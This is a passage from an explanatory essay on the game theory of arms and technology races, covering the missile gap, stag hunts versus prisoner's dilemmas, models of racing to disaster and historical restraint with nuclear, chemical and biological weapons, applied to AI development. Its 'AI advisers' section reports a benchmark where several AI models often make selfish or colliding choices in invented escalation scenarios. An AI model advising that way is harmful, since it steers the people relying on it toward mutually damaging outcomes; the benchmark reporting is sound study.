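New intelligence, including satellite photographs, closed the gap in September 1961. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) estimated that the Soviet Union had 10 to 25 launchers and predicted 75 to 125 by mid-1963, a range that included the true figure of 91. The Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers and predicted about 250. In its dissent, which appears in another release of the document, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), it cited Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one reason to believe that the Soviet Union had many missiles.

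Inferring strength from hostility can feed a spiral. But the missile gap doesn't fit Jervis's model perfectly, because Khrushchev wanted Americans to believe his boasts. In 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed to build such a large nuclear arsenal. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more long-range land-based missiles than the United States.

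### Telling the two games apart

Leaders who mistake a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma will see no point in reassuring a rival. They will race, the rival will probably race in response, and each will think this confirms its view. But mutual racing is an equilibrium in both games, so it can't show which one they are in. Observers can distinguish the games by what an actor does when it is confident that its rival will hold back, because it will then hold back too in a stag hunt but race in a prisoner's dilemma.

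Statements of intent are weak evidence that AI developers are in a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. When asked at Davos in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied, "I think so", and Amodei said he would prefer that (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Someone in a stag hunt would say this, but someone in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because they also gain if rivals slow down. Accepting inspections that would expose cheating is better evidence of a stag hunt, as is matching a rival's small concession when exploiting it would be easy.

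Even a state's behaviour can mislead investigators about whether it faced a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after the United States had given up its own, which looks like a prisoner's dilemma. But Soviet leaders would have done the same in a stag hunt if they believed, as Ken Alibek did, that the American programme continued in secret. Investigators therefore need to know what leaders believed as well as what they did.

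The same danger can fit several games. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to compare 1,612 descriptions of AI risks with six simple games. The model classified 604 as involving strategic choices by several actors and matched each of these to three games on average. The instructions encouraged multiple matches, so the average may overstate the ambiguity. Still, risk descriptions often leave out how much each side would gain or lose, and those gains and losses determine which game applies.

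### How doubt can sustain cooperation

In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, two perfectly rational players who know each other to be rational will race in every round. Neither has a reason to pace in the last round, because the other player will have no later chance to reward it. Both expect this, so pacing in the second-last round can't earn a reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

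David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that a little doubt about a rival's type can change this. Suppose B might be playing tit for tat, which means pacing in the first round and then copying A's last move. Each round has the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma (3 each for pacing together, 1 each for racing together, 4 for racing alone and 0 for pacing alone). Over ten rounds against tit for tat, A earns 13 by always racing and 31 by pacing until the last round and then racing. If B instead races from the start, A earns only 1 less by pacing in the first round and racing afterwards than by always racing.

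If there is more than a 1 in 19 chance that B plays tit for tat, A therefore does better by starting with pacing than by always racing. With 100 rounds, a chance of 1 in 199 is enough. A selfish B who understands this can gain by behaving like a tit-for-tat player until near the end. Both may then do far better than two players certain of each other's perfect rationality.

Experiments give this idea some support. James Andreoni and John Miller (1993) found that people cooperated more when they knew they might be facing a computer that played tit for tat. But the mechanism weakens near the end of a game, and a company may think it is near the end if it expects the next AI model to give someone a permanent lead.

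### How doubt can prolong a race

A company may instead suspect that its rival will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study two companies that would each prefer to stop if the other did. A company that stops cannot resume development, unlike in their pacing model. Each company learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped, and neither knows whether its rival is rational or a "crazy type" that always races.

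The companies can avoid disaster by stopping together or by one stopping first in the hope that the other will follow. The table uses Fudenberg and Koh's example, treating their unit of time as a year. "Trust" is the probability that a company's rival is rational.

| Average delay before news of a stop arrives | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | Result when trust is 8.3% |
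|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30.1% | Rational companies may stop together or race until disaster |
| 2 years | 8.7% | 17.4% | Both race until disaster |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | 18.5% | 7.9% | Stopping first is better than racing for ever |

Faster news that a rival has stopped makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it also tempts each company to keep racing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. A modest improvement in monitoring can therefore break an agreement to stop together before monitoring is good enough for one company to stop first. If both companies were certain that the other was rational, racing until disaster would be an equilibrium only if the news took more than 15 years to arrive on average.

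Very little trust is enough in this example because the race carries a 63 per cent chance of disaster a year. If the chance were 45 per cent and news took two years to arrive, the companies would need 38 per cent trust to avoid certain disaster. The model also assumes that the danger ends when both companies stop. If existing systems remained dangerous, a severe but constant risk would not make companies stop, because stopping would not reduce it.

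### Taboos and exaggerated fears

Sometimes people cooperate because they don't weigh every choice from scratch. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a widespread belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong helps explain why nobody has done so since 1945. Fear of retaliation doesn't fully explain this, because the United States also refrained from using them against opponents that had no nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would have to destroy the "tabu" around atomic weapons, so the taboo seems to have constrained even leaders who disliked it.

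A taboo against using nuclear weapons can prevent leaders from persuading themselves in a crisis that one small bomb would be justified. It also gives everyone a clear line, which can help them cooperate, as players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment did when they knew the threshold. The taboo's strength is uncertain. In a survey that Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017, about 60 per cent of Americans approved of a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Leaders may also have avoided using nuclear weapons for practical reasons, such as not wanting to encourage other countries to use them.

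Exaggerating a danger can also produce cooperation. Suppose two companies are in the prisoner's dilemma described above, but both wrongly believe that a lone racer would suffer damage that cuts its payoff from 4 to 2. They then think they are in a stag hunt. If they trust each other, both pace and get 3, whereas if they had judged the danger correctly, both would race and get 1. Both companies must make the mistake, because if only one exaggerates the danger, it may pace while its rival races. The shared mistake can also lead both companies to give up a technology that was safe enough to use.

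The theory of nuclear winter may be a real example. In 1983 a group of scientists including Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could cause severe global cooling. Other scientists soon predicted a milder effect, though some recent models again show severe cooling. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had been a strong reason for him to act against the nuclear danger.

Exaggerated fear of a rival usually makes people less willing to hold back from developing a dangerous technology, as it did when Rotblat overestimated the threat of a German bomb. People warned about an AI race can easily come to fear both the technology and the rival, since they hear that the technology is dangerous and that somebody else is about to build it.

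### Copying whoever succeeds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models actors who copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best choice. Actors race in pairs for a prize much larger than anything they earn along the way. An unsafe actor moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Actors who finish at the same time share the prize.

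The next table shows average earnings per unit of time, counting the prize as 1 and ignoring the small sums earned during the race. A safe actor facing an unsafe one always loses the race and earns nothing.

| Chance of a setback | Each earns if both are safe | Each earns if both are unsafe | Unsafe actor earns against a safe one | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | Unsafe |
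| 60% | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Unsafe |
| 70% | 0.5 | 0.23 | 0.45 | Unsafe |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.15 | Safe |

At a 60 per cent risk, the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma. If half of them are unsafe, the unsafe ones earn an average of 0.45 and the safe ones 0.25. Safe actors therefore copy the unsafe ones until everyone is unsafe and earns 0.3, although everyone would earn 0.5 if all were safe.

At a 70 per cent risk, the game is a stag hunt, because an actor facing a safe rival earns more by being safe too. Two careful reasoners who trusted each other could therefore both stay safe. But in an evenly divided population, unsafe actors earn more on average (0.34 against 0.25), so unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation. Even a mostly safe population tends to end up unsafe, because actors occasionally change their behaviour at random and others copy those who succeed.

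Han and colleagues find that this conflict between what spreads and what benefits the group arises for risks between 33 and 78 per cent. They conclude that regulation would help in that range but could be harmful below 33 per cent, where the group earns more by racing unsafely. This conclusion leaves out people outside the race who might bear some of the damage. The model also uses a population of 100, while the AI frontier has only a handful of companies. These companies can plan ahead as well as copy.

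*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* compares a similar model with the choices of human players. When actors in the model closely imitated success, the best strategy depended on the maximum risk. At 10 per cent it was to always play unsafe, at 60 per cent to start unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90 per cent to start safe and then copy the rival. But the model fitted the human data best when imitation was weak and actors often changed strategy at random, so imitation of success may explain only a small part of what people do in such races.

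### AI advisers

AI systems that advise governments and companies might make these mistakes too. Cobben and colleagues tested 15 models on 1,535 invented scenarios, including military escalation and election manipulation. In the main test, each model played against a copy of itself without communicating. On average, the models chose what was best for both sides together 61 per cent of the time.

| Model | Best joint choice in prisoner's dilemmas | Best joint choice in stag hunts |
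|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 57% |

A model that scores highly in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't necessarily give a particular client good advice. A government that follows Claude's advice and cooperates can lose badly to one that follows Grok's. The stag-hunt scores are more worrying because mutual cooperation gives each side its best result. If two copies of a model chose independently and cooperated with each other 57 per cent of the time, each copy's own cooperation rate would be about 75 per cent. That would be enough in the two-company example above, but it is well below the 87 per cent that six companies need.

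An official could also get different advice by describing the same conflict differently. When the researchers added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models chose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in prisoner's dilemmas and in Chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but both face disaster if neither does. Given the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma without a story, the models made the selfish choice about 91 per cent of the time.

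Cobben and colleagues also gave six models descriptions of arrangements that might help. A trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised the share of best joint choices by 31 percentage points, the largest improvement. Contracts raised it by only 3 points overall. In Chicken, they increased collisions from 6 to 38 per cent of games, as models that were told the other side would back down often went ahead. Non-binding messages also increased collisions, to 26 per cent.

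Companies have since replaced the models tested with more capable ones, but the more capable of the 15 did not clearly make better joint choices. Each scenario was a single decision, so an adviser could not build a reputation or respond to a rival's earlier moves. Before relying on an AI adviser in a real negotiation, a government would need to test it in repeated games against different models and with several descriptions of the same dispute.

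## The record of restraint across dangerous technologies

Free riding, races and misjudgement explain how restraint can fail, but not how often it does. People have sometimes expected many more failures than occurred. When a reporter asked President Kennedy on 21 March 1963 whether he still had any hope of a nuclear test ban, he replied that he was haunted by the feeling that by 1970, "unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and by 1975, 15 or 20 (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

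In 1963, Kennedy feared that at least 11 more countries might acquire nuclear weapons within 12 years. The number of nuclear-armed states has since risen by only five, to nine at the start of 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *World nuclear forces* (2026). But Kennedy was describing what might happen without an agreement, so the low number doesn't prove that he misjudged the danger. The partial test ban that the superpowers agreed to in the summer of 1963 can explain only part of the result, because a new nuclear state could test underground or refuse to sign.

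Kennedy's pessimism was typical. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of intelligence estimates and expert forecasts and found that most predicted a faster spread than occurred. Early forecasters focused on which countries could build a bomb and paid too little attention to which ones wanted to. They sometimes underestimated the pace, too. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, a CIA report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Forecasters had suspected every state that went on to build a bomb, but also many that didn't.

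Alarming forecasts of proliferation may have helped to prevent it, since they influenced American decisions to strengthen efforts against it.

### Why so few states have nuclear weapons

A state with a powerful ally has less need for its own bomb. India's 1974 nuclear test showed that a country outside both superpowers' alliances could build one. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the United States then repeated its promises to protect allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. Exporting countries also drew up a "trigger list" of nuclear items that they would sell only under international safeguards.

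*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* argues that American sanctions work mainly by deterring states from starting a nuclear weapons programme, so they look ineffective if we count only the programmes they ended. Suppose 20 states would like a bomb, and 16 of them depend on American trade or protection. If the threat of sanctions deters those 16 and the other four go ahead anyway, sanctions will have prevented four-fifths of the programmes but failed in every observable case. The argument is hard to test because a state that depends on American protection has two reasons not to build a bomb. It could lose that protection, and it needs a bomb less while the protection lasts.

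Researchers also struggle to measure the effect of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some argue that it mostly attracts states that had already decided against the bomb, and that it could not restrain a state that felt seriously threatened. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* concludes that the treaty has probably helped limit proliferation, but that nobody is likely to settle the question because there is no world without the treaty for comparison.

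Bell (2023) considers American non-proliferation policies successful overall, though they sometimes conflict. For example, helping a country with civilian nuclear power gives Washington influence over that country's nuclear programme but can also spread the knowledge needed to build a bomb. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, writes that the United States has generally responded to allies' doubts about its protection with a combination of reassurance and coercion. He reports little evidence that American disarmament policy affected whether key countries committed to non-proliferation.

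If these accounts are right, the conditions for collective action against the spread of nuclear weapons were unusually favourable. One very powerful state wanted to prevent it, took on much of the effort and could punish many of those who resisted, and its main rival largely shared that aim. Olson's theory predicts that such a group will do fairly well. The United States and China could perhaps restrict AI development in other countries in a similar way, but no third power could impose such restrictions on them.

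The arrangement may not last. CNAS's *Toward a More Proliferated World?* (2020) credits treaties, American security commitments and penalties with slowing proliferation, but gives new reasons to doubt that they will keep working. SIPRI reports that all nine nuclear states strengthened their arsenals in 2025. The world total of about 12,187 warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired ones, and new warheads will probably soon outnumber those dismantled each year. DW reports that more governments are again relying on nuclear weapons for their defence. Even an outright ban can lose members, as withdrawals in 2025 and 2026 from the ban on anti-personnel mines show.

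### Technologies that people left alone

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which people delayed or abandoned a technology that looked promising. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) includes radioactive "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up as a weapon. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima never got past the planning stage. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas's longer list has about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need much more investigation.

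Fear of harm explains only some of these cases. Others ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or doubts that the technology would work. Delay can also result from a mistake rather than restraint. For centuries, investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

Katja Grace's research organisation, AI Impacts, looks for a narrower kind of case. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers actors who might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on them. So far the organisation has investigated three cases in detail:

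- **Geoengineering**, or deliberately cooling the planet. It might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
- **Nuclear power.** Some countries banned it. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
- **Human challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one came only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

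Estimates of the cost of restraint are rough. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values the nuclear power that countries gave up at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, plus thousands of lives. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the cost in some cases at tens of billions of dollars.

The organisation's own main doubt is whether anyone was really tempted. Suppose a vaccine that arrived a month early would have been worth $1 trillion to the world but only $1 billion to its maker. By waiting, the company would have given up only a thousandth of the world's benefit, whereas breaking the rules of medical ethics might have lost it its reputation. Regulators had little reason to encourage the company to break them either, since people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for delaying something good.

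These cases suggest that societies can turn down large benefits and that useful technologies are not unstoppable, but they are poor evidence of good governance. If stricter rules on nuclear power cause thousands of deaths a year, as AI Impacts estimates, the restraint may have done more harm than the accidents it prevented would have.

Scientists have the most influence while a field is young. In the 1970s, biologists worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They first banned some experiments and then regulated them, in a process best known for the 1975 Asilomar conference. Under a temporary ban, researchers delay their work rather than give up the technology. But informal restraint can collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than 20-fold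 within two years.

### Which features go with success

The following table compares seven cases. The ratings are rough judgements, particularly for how easily outsiders could check compliance.

| Technology | Incentive to go ahead | Capable actors | Ease of checking | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | High military value, little commercial value | A few dozen states at most have tried or considered it | Fairly good at declared sites | Treaty with inspections, backed by alliances and sanctions | Nine nuclear states; most programmes abandoned |
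| Chemical weapons | Limited military value | Many states | Moderate | Ban with inspections | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| Biological weapons | Limited military value | Many states | Poor | Ban without inspections | Large secret Soviet programme |
| CFCs | Modest profits, with substitutes available | A few large producers and many users | Good, through air samples | Phase-out with trade penalties and aid | Emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals down by more than 95% |
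| Geoengineering | Very large shared benefit, little private profit | Large countries | Probably good for large-scale use | Mostly informal opposition | Little research and no large-scale use |
| Nuclear power | Cheaper or cleaner energy, with benefits widely spread | Many states and companies | Good | Bans in some countries, strict safety rules in others | Fewer and more expensive plants |
| Challenge trials | Faster vaccines, with unclear profit | Drug companies and researchers | Good | Approval by ethics boards | Rare |

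Comparing chemical and biological weapons suggests that inspections make treaties more effective. Many states could make either kind of weapon, and neither was as useful as nuclear weapons. But only the chemical treaty has inspectors, and it has the better record. However, the chemical treaty came into force after the Cold War and the biological treaty during it, so better relations between the great powers could explain part of the difference.

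Restraint seems to depend less on having few actors than one might expect, because the chemical weapons treaty achieved a good deal even though many countries had the industry to make such weapons. The size of the private gain from a technology may matter more. A general halt to frontier AI would require a major industry to give up most of its business, which neither the weapons treaties nor the phase-out of CFCs did.

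Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Even if private gain, number of actors and ease of checking were each rated only high or low, there would be eight possible combinations, so at least one would have no example. No case in the table has both large private profit and poor checking, the combination most relevant to some kinds of AI.

*Fear and Collective Efficacy Under Abstract Risk*, a theoretical essay posted on a forum, argues that American regulation of railways, electricity and nuclear technology worked because the harms were visible, the industries had central points that government could control, and permanent agencies built expertise. Internet platforms and financial derivatives lacked some of these features. The essay counts nuclear regulation as effective, while AI Impacts thinks American nuclear safety rules are badly mistaken. They can reach different conclusions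 from the same facts because the essay considers whether government controlled the technology, while AI Impacts considers whether that control was worthwhile.

### Is AI harder to govern than earlier weapons?

In the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI will be harder to govern than nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. He lists five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several actors decide independently, each one's choice can harm the rest, each does better by defecting whatever the others do, everyone would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection, and enforcement is difficult. The first four describe a prisoner's dilemma with any number of players.

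He then rates how strongly each condition applies, as low (10), medium (100), high (1,000) or extreme (10,000). His "Tragedy Index" is the geometric mean of the five ratings, which is the fifth root of their product.

| Problem | Actors | Harm to others | Pressure to defect | Shared loss | Enforcement difficulty | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rivalry | Low | Extreme | High | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
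| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Bank runs | Extreme | High | High | Medium | High | 1,000 |
| Transformative AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |

Dasdan describes the difficulty of governing AI as "orders-of-magnitude" greater than in the other cases, but on his index it is only about four times as great. That figure depends on the scale. AI's ratings total three steps more than those for nuclear rivalry, and if each step doubled the number instead of multiplying it by ten, AI would score only 1.5 times as high. Dasdan acknowledges that the choice of ten is somewhat arbitrary and says the index is mainly useful for ranking problems.

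The ranking has weaknesses too. He gives the present competition over AI, as distinct from a race to superintelligence, four ratings of high and one of extreme. He reports an index of about 1,000 for it, but his formula gives 1,585. Bank runs score the same as nuclear rivalry, yet by his account deposit insurance largely solved them. A high score is therefore a poor guide to whether a simple remedy exists.

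Dasdan's argument about the shared loss also undermines one of his other conditions. He thinks a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that even the winner should expect to lose by it. A company that believed this would prefer to hold back if its rivals did too, as in a stag hunt, so racing would not always be its best choice. Dasdan admits that companies may ignore or underestimate the danger, which would restore the incentive to race, but better evidence might correct that mistake.

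In a separate comparison, Dasdan finds AI worse placed for restraint than earlier weapons on all eight dimensions he considers, including verification, entry barriers and the availability of substitutes. Some of these dimensions overlap. He counts AI's mixture of military and economic value under both "strategic value" and "convergence", and this mixture is also much of the reason military and civilian AI are hard to separate. He puts chemical and biological weapons in a single column and calls both observable, although the Soviet Union hid a huge biological programme. He also calls AI development unobservable, which is too strong for training runs that need very large numbers of chips.

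He also cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on such weapons. Armies at war have far less reason to hold back than rivals at peace, so the example is weak evidence about whether a peacetime agreement could work.

His conclusion may still be broadly right. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Maas notes that several abandoned technologies had a long and uncertain path to success with no profitable uses along the way, or belonged to a single institution that could cancel them. AI has several developers, and they can sell each new model. AI Impacts notes that a nuclear plant under construction is easy to recognise, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. It adds that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as dangerous as one, whereas a single powerful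 AI system might threaten the whole world. If so, rules that worked as well as those for nuclear power could still be inadequate for AI.

### Missing cases and lucky escapes

People may find it easiest to give up technologies that were not very useful. Maas suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in early twentieth-century America because petrol cars seemed more masculine and better suited to touring. But batteries also fell behind petrol engines, so drivers may have given up little. Teller's enormous bomb may likewise have offered little military advantage over smaller ones. Maas replies that people too readily assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. In a few of his cases, treaty commitments, public pressure or concern about risk does seem to have been decisive.

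Measuring how common restraint is requires a list of restrained technologies and a comparable list of those that went ahead. If all 160 candidates on Maas's list were genuine cases of restraint, the rate would be 80 per cent out of 200 dangerous technologies, but 8 per cent out of 2,000. Maas thinks the true number of cases is probably higher than his list suggests, because an idea that nobody pursued often leaves few records.

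Historical evidence generally favours whatever lasts, so someone who studies only existing weapons will miss those that states chose not to build. *No True Scotland*, a newsletter post by Maas (criticalmaas), describes a similar gap in the record of ancient building. In the second century, the Kushan built wooden towers near what is now Peshawar. They were 400 to 700 feet tall, far taller than almost anything in Rome, but they burned down completely, and a historian who looked only at the stone that remains would miss them.

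Secret violations, by contrast, probably make the recent record of any ban that is hard to check look better than it is. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention 17 years before Pasechnik's defection. If a violation that began in 2010 took as long to come to light, it would still be unknown.

Luck is the hardest explanation to rule out for the absence of nuclear war since 1945. If the risk of war had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been less than 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 44 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 92 per cent. The absence of war is therefore good evidence that the average risk was well below 5 per cent a year, but it is only weak evidence about whether the risk was closer to 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Over the next century, an annual risk of 1 per cent would mean about a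 63 per cent chance of war, while an annual risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 10 per cent chance.

Such calculations also assume that someone would have survived to record a failure. If a technology's first serious accident would kill everyone, anyone alive will have seen no such accident, however dangerous the technology is. This effect, sometimes called the anthropic shadow, matters less for nuclear weapons. A single accidental explosion, or a war between two small nuclear states, would have left billions of survivors, so the absence of either is evidence of safety.

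Near-misses, such as the false alarms of the Cuban missile crisis, can reveal danger even when no disaster follows. Historians can count these incidents, but nobody knows how close each one came to war. If ten incidents had each carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a war, the world would have had a 35 per cent chance of escaping all ten. At 1 per cent each, that chance would have been 90 per cent.
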